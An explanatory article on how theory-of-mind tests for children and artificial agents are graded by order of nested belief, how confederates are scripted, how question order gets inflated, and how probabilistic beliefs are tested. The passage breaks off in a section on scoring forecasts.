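# Graded theory-of-mind tests for artificial agents, and how confederates are controlled in them

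## What does a theory-of-mind test for an artificial agent measure?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and to use those attributions to predict or influence what they do. In an everyday example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. Psychologists began testing chimpanzees and children for this ability in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Computer scientists now give versions of the same tests to artificial agents, which are programs that choose their own moves or answers, such as the language models behind chatbots.

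The tester puts the program under test (the *tested agent*) in a situation where another character knows, wants or believes something, then checks whether the agent's answers or moves fit what that character knows, wants or believes. In a graded test, the situations get harder in steps. The easiest require the agent to reason only about facts about the world. Harder ones require it to reason about someone's belief, then about a belief about a belief, and some involve beliefs held with different degrees of confidence.

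### Why false belief became the standard test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage who could not reach some bananas. The bananas hung too high, lay outside the bars, lay outside with a box in the way, or lay outside with a box in the way that had cement blocks on it. Sarah then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes came on the tape with the cement blocks.

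Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah attributed to the actor a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to make predictions. The name is still used, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* warns that it prejudges whether people use anything much like a theory to predict each other. They may instead use their own minds as a model.

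They acknowledged that this experiment could not rule out simpler explanations. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she herself would do in the cage. Nothing in the tapes distinguished the actor's view of the situation from Sarah's, so anyone who could solve the banana problem could make the right prediction without considering what the actor was thinking.

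Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, and other philosophers proposed solving this problem with tests in which the actor's belief differs from reality. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, wanted the experimenters to vary what the actor had seen. For example, Sarah could watch somebody turn the key while the actor looks away, or sneak the box off behind a screen, and the experimenters could then see what she expects the actor to do. If her predictions followed what he had and had not seen across many such changes, an explanation that mentioned only behaviour would become very complicated, while one that mentioned beliefs would stay fairly simple. Bennett thought this difference in complexity was what justified attributing beliefs about beliefs.

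Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983) turned the idea into stories for children aged three to nine. In the best-known one, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. The child is asked where Maxi will look. A child who attributes to Maxi the belief he left with says the cupboard, while one who goes by the facts says the drawer. This is a *false-belief task*, a test in which someone's belief differs from reality, so that using the facts to predict what they will do gives the wrong answer. Children begin to pass at around four, though the age shifts with the version of the task. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that younger children consistently name the object's real location rather than guessing, and that children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently right.

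Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified the task for autistic children, and Bloom and German (2000) describe the result, the Sally-Anne task, as the standard version. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble (the belief question) and, as controls, where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children passed the belief question, against 23 of 27 typically developing children. All 61 children answered both control questions correctly, so the researchers could conclude that those who failed the belief question had not simply lost track of the story.

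Even when a child answers every control question correctly, failing the test is weaker evidence than it seems that the child lacks the concept of belief. Bloom and German point out that the child must also work out that Sally could not have seen the switch. Alan Leslie, one of the three researchers behind the Sally-Anne version, later argued that three-year-olds already have the concept of belief and fail because they cannot yet suppress the answer that matches reality.

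### Four grades of task

The marble serves for all four grades.

An agent can solve a *zeroth-order task* without attributing beliefs to anyone, using only facts about the world or someone's past actions. Examples are answering "Where is the marble now?" and guessing where Anne will put the marble today when she has put it in the box every day this week.

The ordinary Sally-Anne question is a *first-order task* because answering it requires attributing a belief to another agent, in this case Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket.

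A *second-order task* requires reasoning about one person's belief about another person's belief. Suppose that Sally peeps through the window and sees Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, and that Anne does not notice her. Anne will expect Sally to look in the basket, because she mistakenly believes that Sally still thinks the marble is there. Answering from the marble's real location, or from Sally's own belief, would give the box, which is wrong. Premack and Woodruff had already mentioned embedded thoughts of this sort ("Mary knows that John thinks he will win") and set them aside, remarking that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. A few years later, Perner and Wimmer studied the two-step case in children between five and ten in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*.

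An agent can also hold a *probabilistic belief*, which has a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the window is frosted, and Sally sees only that somebody crossed the room towards the box. She might now be 70 per cent confident that the marble has moved. The prediction depends on her confidence. If she has time to open only one container, she should try the box at 70 per cent and the basket at 30 per cent. Sally's uncertainty about the marble differs from an onlooker's uncertainty about what Sally believes, although both call for probabilities. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes Bayesian methods as the mainstream way to handle the onlooker's uncertainty. In these methods, the program keeps a probability for each mental state the other agent might be in and revises these probabilities as new observations come in.

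The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another graded scale, which psychologists use with children. Western preschoolers usually understand first that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that they can be ignorant of something, then that they can hold false beliefs, and finally that they can hide their emotions. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differing beliefs. This scale ranks kinds of mental state, whereas first and second order rank how deeply one belief is nested inside another. The first-order step alone covers several items on the children's scale.

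### Confederates, and why a test needs them

In all of these scenes, Sally and Anne are *confederates*, which are characters or players whose behaviour the experimenter has fixed in advance by script, rule or algorithm. In experiments with people, a confederate is often an actor who poses as an ordinary participant. In a test for an artificial agent, a confederate may be a character in a story, a scripted figure in a simulated room or an opponent in a game.

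The tester needs confederates to control what the other party sees, because the correct answer depends on what that party knows. If Sally were free to turn round at the door and see Anne move the marble, nobody could mark "the basket" right or wrong without first finding out whether she had.

That is still not enough, because an action depends on a want as well as a belief. If Sally wanted to avoid the marble, she would go to the box while holding the same false belief about where the marble is. Bennett made this a general objection to Premack and Woodruff, who had suggested that an animal might grasp another's purposes before it could infer anything about the other's knowledge. We can infer what someone thinks from their actions only if we assume something about what they want, and vice versa, so an experimenter has to control both. He advised giving the chimpanzee plenty of evidence that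 the other party shares her values and will cooperate with her.

Someone may also leak the answer to the subject. Premack and Woodruff's trainer handed Sarah the photographs in a cardboard box, left the room, and came back only when she rang a bell, so that she could not read the answer off his face. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) explains such care with the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his trainer's involuntary movements. Much of this is easier in software, because a simulated confederate has no face to control and the tester can look up exactly what it perceived at each moment, which no one can do for a person or a chimpanzee.

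### Three things a tester can record

Even if the confederates behave exactly as planned, researchers must still choose what to record, and three different things are all called theory-of-mind results.

A theory-of-mind test can measure three things. The first is the agent's answer to a question about belief, such as where Sally thinks her marble is. The second is its prediction of an action, such as where Sally will look. Experimenters often treat these as variants of one question, and *Three-year-olds’ theories of mind in actions and words* gives both as wordings of the typical task. But the prediction requires slightly more, since it also depends on Sally wanting the marble and acting on what she thinks. The third is what the agent itself does. In this kind of test, the experimenter puts the agent in the room, gives it the goal of saving Sally a wasted trip, and asks it nothing. If it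 fetches the marble from the box before she reaches the basket, it has done what someone who understood her mistake would do.

Bennett already preferred actions as evidence in 1978, for a reason that also applies to machines. When the chimpanzee Sarah picked a photograph, the experimenters had to assume that she was trying to predict what the actor would do and not, say, choosing the picture she liked. Bennett proposed coordination problems, in which the sensible action for the animal depends on what the other party is about to do, so that her predictions show in how she pursues her own ordinary goals.

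Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, gave the two sides of this divide names that are useful for everything that follows. *Literal theory of mind* is giving the right answer when asked what another agent believes or will do, so it covers both the belief question and the forecast. *Functional theory of mind* is choosing actions that fit what another agent believes or will do, without being asked about it. Their measures differ accordingly. For the literal kind they take the distance between the actions the agent predicted and the actions the other party took; in the simplest case this is just the percentage of wrong predictions. For the functional kind they use regret,

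$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent earned in round $t$ of $T$ rounds, and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best possible response to this particular partner would have earned. Zero regret means that the agent could not have suited its play to the partner any better.

Tests of people rarely separate predicting an opponent's move from acting on that prediction, since someone who expects an opponent to play Rock again will play Paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that testers should not assume this link in language models, because open-weight models from 2023 predicted well over 90% of the moves of an opponent who only ever repeated one move, but still played as if they could not predict them.

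Both measures are behavioural. Riemer and colleagues accept this, and hold that an agent that adapts well to its partners has the capability whether or not it contains anything like an explicit model of another mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement over language models comes from confusing two questions: whether a model gives the answers people give, and whether it reaches them by the same computation. A success rate is direct evidence only on the first question.

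### Which agents, and how they differ from children

Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, usually take these tests in a *grid world*, a simulated floor of squares where figures move around, pick up objects, and see some things but not others. Michelson and colleagues reviewed 21 tasks from research on children and animals, aiming to rebuild them in a grid world. In some tasks the tested agent only watches and then answers, while in others it has to take part, though they note that the distinction is not always clear.

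Researchers usually test language models with a short story followed by a question. In a well-known study summarised by Hu and colleagues, Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to eleven models. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about the level of a six-year-old. Later models routinely pass the classic stories. Researchers also test how language models act by having them play repeated games against a fixed opponent, cooperate in text-based games, or use tools, which are commands that let the model open a container or send a message.

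Comparing an artificial agent with a six-year-old can be a little misleading. A tester can assume that a child has learned from ordinary life to recognise objects, remember where things were and understand that people cannot see through walls. A newly built reinforcement-learning agent has none of these abilities. If it fails, it may have failed at navigation, which is why Michelson and colleagues want the simplest possible sights and controls. A language model, by contrast, has very possibly read the Sally-Anne task and its published variants, so a correct answer may come partly from memory. Testers are also confident that a child who *says* the basket will *act* on that answer, because the child grew up among people. They don't have that reason for confidence in a language model.

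It is easy to repeat a test many times with an artificial agent. Sarah's score of 21 out of 24 came from only six trials per problem. A child who guesses between a basket and a box will be right half the time, and it isn't sensible to tell a child the same story a hundred times. A program can take the test that often, with the names, objects and hiding places changed each time and many copies running in parallel. Michelson and colleagues also wanted people to be able to play the grid-world versions with much the same inputs and controls as the agents, partly to check that a task rebuilt out of coloured squares still gives the results that the original gave with children.

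## What makes a task zeroth-, first- or second-order?

The order of a task is the number of nested beliefs the tested agent has to attribute to others to respond correctly. Logicians write $K_a(p)$ for "a knows that p" and $B_a(p)$ for "a believes that p". Nobody can know something false, so $K_a(p)$ implies $p$, but $B_a(p)$ can hold when $p$ is false. We therefore have to use $B$ to describe Sally's mistake about the marble.

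The operators nest, so $B_{\text{Anne}}(B_{\text{Sally}}(p))$ means that Anne believes that Sally believes $p$. Whoever answers a question about this has a belief of their own as well, and a complete description of what a tested agent $T$ must work out is

$$B_T(B_{a_1}(B_{a_2}(\cdots B_{a_n}(p)\cdots))).$$

This expression has $n+1$ operators, but the order is $n$, because the agent's own belief doesn't count. Setting $n$ to 0, 1 and 2 gives the zeroth-, first- and second-order questions about the marble.

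The definition also requires that a task of order $n$ cannot be solved by lower-order reasoning. The answer to a question with four names and four "thinks" in it may still be obvious to a respondent who ignores three of them.

### Why the numbering clashes

Most of the confusion about orders comes from whether to count the tested agent's own belief. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the $K$ operator to write goals for teams of simulated agents in a house, where $K_a(p)$ holds once agent $a$ has seen $p or been told it by another agent. A goal with $d$ nested operators requires theory of mind of order $d-1$. At depth 1, an agent only has to learn a fact, which is zeroth-order. At depth 2, it has to reason about what a partner knows, which the paper calls first-order. However, the paper's table of orders counts operators, so it labels the same depth-2 pattern "2".

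Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, count the respondent's own mental state as order 1, so their second order is first-order theory of mind. They explain this in a footnote, but they convert orders 0 to 4 of Hi-ToM, another set of nested-belief questions, to their own orders 2 to 5, which matches five orders to only four.

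Games complicate the classification, because a player can do quite well by watching what the opponent does. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, define a 0-ToM player as one that attributes no mental states but still uses the opponent's past moves to estimate how likely each next move is. Their 1-ToM player assumes that it faces a 0-ToM player and estimates what that player expects it to do, which they call a second-order belief. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, likewise attribute first-order beliefs to a player that only tracks the opponent's past choices, and keep "zero-order" for one that learns only which of its own moves have been rewarded.

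| What the tested agent must work out | Order | Depth in Juneja and colleagues | Order in Street and colleagues | Player in Devaine and colleagues | Belief in Sohail and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ball is; what an opponent has played so far | zeroth | 1 | 1 | 0-ToM | first-order |
| Where Sally thinks the ball is; what the opponent expects the agent to play | first | 2 | 2 | 1-ToM | second-order |
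| Where Anne thinks Sally thinks the ball is; what the opponent thinks the agent expects | second | 3 | 3 | 2-ToM | – |

The conversion changes the order assigned to some results. For example, Sohail and colleagues found that a model with second-order beliefs best described how GPT-5 played one of their games. In the second column's terms, GPT-5 was playing at first order.

### One ball, three boxes

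Sally and Anne are in a room where they can both see a ball in box A. Sally leaves. Anne moves the ball to box B, not noticing that Sally is watching through a window. Sally then walks away from the window, and Anne moves the ball to box C.

The zeroth-order answer is C, where Anne's last move put the ball. The first-order answer is B, where Sally thinks the ball is, because the last move she saw, through the window, put it there. The second-order answer is A, where Anne thinks Sally thinks the ball is, because it was there the last time Anne knows Sally saw it. A respondent who answers "B" to the second-order question has worked out what Sally thinks, but not what Anne thinks Sally thinks. One who answers "C" has given the ball's actual location or Anne's own belief about it, which are the same here.

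Changing a single event is enough to spoil this.

| Version of the story | Where is the ball? | Where does Sally think it is? | Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | C | B | A |
| Anne never makes the last move | B | B | A |
| Sally never looks through the window | C | A | A |
| Anne notices Sally at the window | C | B | B |
| Sally never leaves | C | C | C |

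Without the last move, the zeroth- and first-order answers are the same. The standard second-order task for children works this way, including the original version, which *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) summarises. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. Mary goes home, and the ice-cream man tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way there, the ice-cream man meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know this, so he thinks Mary will go to the park. A child who says John thinks she will go to the church is wrong, but the tester can't tell whether the child answered with the van's actual location or with where Mary thinks it is.

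Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used a story with a third location to distinguish zeroth-order from first-order mistakes. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box, and he sees her through the window without her noticing. While both children are out of the room, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The researchers asked 72 children aged five and six where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and 17 per cent of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65 per cent were first-order ("the toy box", where Murat thinks the chocolate is) and 29 per cent were zeroth-order ("the TV stand", where it really was). Most of the children who failed were already reasoning about a belief, but one level too low. Earlier results with this kind of story had conflicted. In one study no child gave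 the zeroth-order answer, while in the preliminary results of another 60 per cent of answers were zeroth-order.

Without the window, the first- and second-order answers coincide, so a respondent can correctly answer a question about what Anne thinks Sally thinks by working out only what Sally thinks. This is *order inflation*, in which a question's wording suggests a higher order of reasoning than the respondent needs. The *effective order* is the lowest order of reasoning that suffices for the correct answer. It depends on the script (what the tester has arranged for each confederate to see) as well as the question's wording.

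### How earlier tests set the order

Nematzadeh and colleagues generated thousands of short stories about an object that moves from one container to another, and asked four questions about them: where the object was at first, where it is now, where Sally will look for it (first-order), and where Anne thinks Sally will look (second-order). The first- and second-order questions have the same answer in the true-belief and false-belief stories, and different answers only in the third type, the second-order false-belief stories.

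They trained small neural networks of the time on these stories. One kind, a memory network, often mastered the second-order question but failed the first-order one, which people don't do. Its median first-order accuracy was near 50 per cent on the two kinds of false-belief story. The researchers suspected that this was because the correct second-order answer is the original container in both kinds, so the network could learn a single reply, while the correct first-order answer changes from one kind to the other. When they altered the data so that the first-order answer (incorrectly) stayed the same as well, median accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent everywhere. The network's success on the second-order question evidently depended little on second-order reasoning.

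Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, set a task's order by moving figures around a simulated floor plan, then described the simulation to language models in text. A main room opens onto three side rooms. In the first-order version, Green puts a ball in Room 2 while Red watches. Red then goes into Room 1 and shuts the door, and Green moves the ball to Room 3, so Red still believes that the ball is in Room 2. The second-order version continues from there. Green shuts itself in Room 2, and Red walks to Room 3 and sees the ball. Red now knows where the ball is, but Green wrongly believes that Red still thinks it is in Room 2.

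This design is careful in one respect, since the extra order comes from extra events and not merely from a longer question. But the ball has been in only two places, so the zeroth- and first-order answers to the second version are the same, as they are with the ice-cream van. Ma and colleagues made 100 instances of each task. Without any worked example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly identified the nearest object after a sequence of moves 83 per cent of the time, and Ma and colleagues list higher-order beliefs among its weak points. These results are now dated, but the design is still of interest.

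Street and colleagues determined a task's order from its wording. Their Multi-Order Theory of Mind Q&A has seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters and twenty statements to judge true or false. Ten of the statements nest mental states, from order 2 to order 6 by the researchers' count. The other ten give plain facts about the characters and contain two to six propositions, so a respondent who only has trouble following long sentences will fail those too. More than 29,000 people in the UK judged one statement each.

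GPT-4, tested in January 2024, did as well as the human sample overall. Its accuracy from order 3 to order 6 was 94.6, 73.2, 82.1 and 92.9 per cent, and the human figures were 92.9, 82.1, 98.2 and 82.1. Only the human lead at order 5 was statistically significant, so the paper's claim that GPT-4 "exceeds adult performance" at order 6 is based on a non-significant difference. Each order had only 14 different statements. The human figure is the share of statements that the majority got right, which is a more favourable measure than a typical person's accuracy.

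Neither GPT-4's scores nor people's fall steadily as the order rises. GPT-4 did almost as well at order 6 as at order 3, and people did best at order 5. This is odd because we would expect each order to be harder than the one before if every order added a step of reasoning.

### Counting events instead of verbs

In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a way to check each question for order inflation. They write a story as a list of events in time order. Each event includes a piece of news about the thing in question, such as the ball's location, and records who received the news and who saw whom receive it. They then treat the question as a chain of names and list its prefixes. "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the ball is?" gives the chain [Anne, Sally], whose prefixes are [Anne] and [Anne, Sally].

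For each prefix they look for the latest event that supports it. In the complete three-box story, the latest event to inform Anne about the ball is her own move to C. The latest event that Anne knows Sally witnessed is the ball lying in A at the start. The scene at the window doesn't support [Anne, Sally], because Sally was watching Anne and Anne was not watching Sally. If $s_j$ is the event that supports the $j$-th prefix of a question $q$ about a thing $x$, and the chain has $k$ names, the effective order is the number of different events in the list:

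$$r(q,x) = |\{s_1,\ldots,s_k\}| \le k.$$

Here $r=2$ and $k=2$, so the question has "full effective order." If Sally never leaves, Anne's last move supports both prefixes, and $r$ falls to 1.

You et al. describe three ways for layers to collapse. Two people may have witnessed the same event together, so including the second name in the question adds nothing. Someone may have left the room while nothing happened to the object, so the difference between the two people's histories doesn't affect the answer. Or a single sentence in the story may state a nested belief outright, which settles several layers at once.

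They applied the count to existing benchmarks, using the highest-order questions in each. In ToMi, 36.2 per cent of 1,998 second-order questions had full effective order. In ExploreToM, whose stories are generated by a program, only 6.6 per cent of 3,298 second-order questions about locations did, mostly because of idle gaps. In Hi-ToM, 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions did (2.5 per cent). On average, a fourth-order question in Hi-ToM drew on about two distinct events. For 85 per cent of these questions, the correct answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

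The Multi-Order Theory of Mind Q&A did little better, though its stories have no event log, so the researchers had to rely on a language model to mark the supporting events. For statements that Street and colleagues labelled orders 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the mean effective order was 1.00, 1.07, 1.50, 1.50 and 2.00. Almost half of the true statements with three or more nested beliefs were about something the story had stated explicitly. This would help to explain why the scores didn't fall steadily. GPT-4 scored 92.9 per cent at "sixth order" on statements with a mean effective order of two.

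The measure $r$ is not quite the lowest order that suffices, although it shares the name. In the version of the three-box story where Sally never looks through the window, the latest event for [Anne] is still the move to C, and for [Anne, Sally] it is still the ball lying in A, so $r$ remains 2. Yet a respondent who ignores Anne and reports Sally's own belief also says "A". You et al. acknowledge that full effective order rules out layers that share an event but not answers that happen to agree, and they check for those answers separately.

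### HOPTOM and what happened when models took it

To build their own benchmark, HOPTOM, You and colleagues decided who would see what, and which questions to ask, before writing any of the stories. They made ten plots with elements such as secret observation, deception, misunderstandings and late arrivals, varied the names, objects and settings of each plot ten times, and wrote every variant both as prose and as dialogue. Each of the 200 resulting texts has five certified questions (those with $r=k$), one at each order from first to fifth. The researchers checked each certified question by hand against its list of supporting events. Each text also has four control questions, which contain as many names but have a collapsed layer or an answer that coincides with a simpler one. Respondents write free-form answers.

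In September 2026, four language models answered the certified questions under direct prompting, meaning without extended thinking. Twenty people from an online panel also answered questions on three of the stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Respondent | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
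| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Mean of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Twenty people | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

With thinking disabled, the four models' scores fell from 73.5 to 20.0 per cent, which looks very different from the up-and-down scores on the older test. The same models averaged 60.5 per cent at fourth order and 57.9 per cent at fifth when thinking was enabled.

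The answer format also affects scores. When given seven options to choose from, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0 to 92.4 per cent on the prose stories, counting certified questions and controls together. GPT-6 Sol rose only from 55.4 to 58.3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. You et al. rightly point out that options supply cues and allow elimination, but that should help every model to some degree. A 58-point rise in only one of four models suggests that its open-ended score measures something besides its ability to follow who knows what.

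The human results are hard to compare with the models' because the participants could not look back at the story, whereas the models had it in front of them. The human sample was also small. Twenty people answered questions on three stories, giving sixty answers per order, so the 6.7 per cent at fourth order is four correct answers. Unexpectedly, people also did as well at third order as at first. Comparing certified questions with controls is more useful, because the same people answered both under the same conditions. At second order they got 76.7 per cent of the controls right and 31.7 per cent of the certified questions. At fourth order they got 41.7 per cent of the controls right and 6.7 per cent of the certified questions. Questions of the same nominal order are evidently much easier when lower-order reasoning is enough to answer them.

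You and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors in two smaller models whose internals can be inspected, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They blocked each model from attending to one paragraph of the story while it answered, and measured how much less probable its original answer became. When the answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event lowered the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. A drop of 12 nats makes an answer more than 160,000 times less probable. Hiding a paragraph that supported only a shorter prefix lowered the log-probability by half a nat or less.

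Many of the wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question, including 75 per cent of Gemma's fourth-order errors and half of Qwen3's. For these errors the dependence was reversed. The paragraph behind the shorter question mattered most in 81 per cent of cases for Gemma and 90 per cent for Qwen3, and hiding the paragraph behind the full question changed almost nothing. So the models had used evidence from a shallower chain of beliefs, much as Arslan and colleagues' five-year-olds answered for Murat when the question was about Ayla.

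Certification does not exclude questions where a simpler answer is also correct, and these two models scored much higher on such questions. Among certified questions of second order and above, Gemma scored 64 per cent on these and Qwen3 56 per cent, but both scored 10 per cent on the rest.

In another experiment, the researchers had the four larger models only convert each prose story into a list of events, noting who saw each one, and a short program then looked up the answers. Accuracy rose to 70.3 per cent at fourth order and 81.0 per cent at fifth, from 39.3 and 34.8 per cent when the models reasoned step by step in writing. Given a list without mistakes, the program correctly answered all 90 questions in a trial set. Most of the difficulty of fourth-order questions for these models seems to lie in recording who saw what and picking the right event from the record. The method covers only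 beliefs that someone either holds or doesn't, and You and colleagues leave degrees of confidence for later work.

### Should the question name the order?

Even a question whose order has been verified tells the respondent how many levels deep to reason, which arguably removes half of the task. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory-of-mind tasks into two steps. An agent first decides whether to think about other minds, and how many levels deep, and then makes the inference at that depth. The question "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks the ball is?" sets the depth, so it tests only the second step.

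In everyday life, nobody states the order of reasoning, and a higher order is not always better. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road and swerve to the same side because each tried to anticipate the other. They built language-model agents that each use a fixed order of reasoning. A ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings, a ToM-1 agent assumes its partner is ToM-0, and a ToM-2 agent assumes its partner is ToM-1. In their simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose between two options and score only when they choose differently.

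When each agent could see its partner's previous choice, every pair whose orders differed by one scored the maximum of 75 points. Every other pair tested, including two ToM-2 agents, scored 0. A ToM-2 agent therefore scored 75 with a ToM-1 partner and 0 with a ToM-0 partner, although it reasoned the same way with both. To address this, Mu and colleagues propose an agent that models three partners, one of each order, tracks which model has best predicted the real partner's moves, and responds to that model's next prediction.

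People, too, can have the ability to model another mind and not use it. Devaine and colleagues had volunteers play repeatedly against algorithms of different orders. Half of the sessions were presented as hide-and-seek against other people and half as a choice between two slot machines, but the options and feedback were the same. The volunteers beat the algorithms that modelled them when they believed they were playing against people, and lost to the same kind of algorithm when they believed they were gambling. Their powers of inference were presumably the same in both cases, but they saw a reason to think about a mind only when they believed they had a human opponent.

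Some language models can choose a depth of reasoning without being told which to use. In 2025, Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors against algorithms at levels 0, 1 and 2. According to the model they fitted to its choices, GPT-5 tended to reason exactly one level above its opponent. Human players did this reliably only against the level-0 algorithm.

Naming the order in the question still has the advantage of isolating the inference. If an agent that has to find its own depth fails, the tester doesn't know whether it chose the wrong depth or chose correctly and then made a mistake. But naming the order doesn't guarantee that the respondent will reason at that order. Arslan and colleagues asked children a question that named two people, and most of the children who got it wrong answered as if it had named only one. Arslan and colleagues explain this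 as a choice of strategy, in which a child uses the kind of reasoning that has worked before and moves up an order after learning that the answer was wrong. Most of Gemma's and Qwen3's second-order errors were of the same kind, giving the belief of the last person named.

The objection is therefore stronger against successes than against failures, because an agent that fails a certified second-order question does so even though the question supplies the depth. An agent that passes has shown that it can reach the answer when told whose belief about whose belief matters, but it may never think to reason that way unprompted. To test whether an agent can choose the depth itself, the tester has to give it a task instead of asking about beliefs, as in EnactToM, where nobody tells the agents whose knowledge the task depends on.

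## How can a test measure beliefs held with probability?

A question with two possible answers shows which answer someone favours but not how confident they are. If Sally is 55 per cent confident that the marble is in the box, she will look in the box, and she will do the same at 99 per cent. A tested agent that answers "the box" in both cases gets full marks, whether or not it can tell the two cases apart. But Sally's confidence affects what she does when a mistake would have serious consequences. She might then ask Anne first if she were 55 per cent confident, but not if she were 99 per cent confident.

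Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) point out in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* that tests of language models typically treat a belief as either held or not held. To test for degrees of confidence, the tester needs a situation in which the right degree is known.

### Two urns and four draws

Urn 1 is 70 per cent red balls and urn 2 is 30 per cent red, and the rest are blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn, then draws balls from it one at a time, putting each one back. Sally, the confederate, knows all this. She sees two red draws and leaves. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the balls come from urn 1 should be

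$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7^2}{0.5\times 0.7^2+0.5\times 0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 0.845.$$

The tested agent sees these draws too, and stays for two more, both blue. Two reds and two blues are equally likely from either urn, so the agent's own belief is 0.5. Anne saw only the first red draw and doesn't know that there was a second before Sally left, so she should put Sally's belief at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7.

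The zeroth-, first- and second-order answers are therefore 0.5, 0.845 and 0.7. An agent that answers 0.5 when asked what Sally believes has given its own belief. An agent that answers 0.845 when asked what Anne thinks Sally believes has ignored Anne's perspective. If the tester had asked only which urn Sally favours, "urn 1" would have been correct at both first and second order.

The second-order answer depends on Anne not knowing about the second draw. Suppose she knows that Sally saw a second ball, but not its colour. Given the first red ball, the second is red with probability 0.58, which would raise Sally's confidence to 0.845, and blue with probability 0.42, which would lower it to 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but Anne now thinks that Sally's confidence is either 0.845 or 0.5, and doesn't know which.

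In *ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a language model keeps a list of what its conversation partner might believe, with a confidence level for each entry. Those levels describe the model's confidence in its guesses, which is easy to confuse with the partner's own confidence in those beliefs.

The urn test has the same problem of effective order as the ball and the boxes. Anne's own belief about the urn is also 0.7, so an agent can answer the second-order question correctly by reporting what Anne thinks of the urn rather than what she thinks Sally believes. The tester can prevent this by bringing Anne back, after Sally has gone, to watch the two blue draws. Anne has then seen one red and two blue draws, so her own belief is 0.3, but she still attributes a belief of 0.7 to Sally.

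These numbers are correct only if the tester fixes Sally's prior, what she sees and how she updates, and tells the tested agent all three. If Sally's initial confidence in urn 1 had been 0.2, the same two red balls would have raised it to 0.58. If the tester doesn't say that Sally follows Bayes' rule, an agent that expects people to update cautiously could reasonably estimate her confidence at 0.75.

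When the agent has to forecast an action, the tester must also specify how Sally's belief determines her action, because the same belief can lead to different forecasts. Suppose Sally assigns urn 1 a probability of 0.845, and the agent must forecast the probability that she bets on it. If she always bets on the more likely urn, the correct forecast is 1. If she bets on each urn with the probability that she assigns to it, the correct forecast is 0.845. Another common rule, the softmax, makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is its expected payoff and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. If a winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays nothing, the forecast should be 0.67 when $\beta=1$ and 0.999 when $\beta=10$.

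### Scoring a forecast

Testers score the probability an agent assigns rather than its success rate, because even perfect reasoning often leads to a wrong guess. In the game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), players sample buttons to find the biased one, and the best possible player succeeds only 67.8 per cent of the time.

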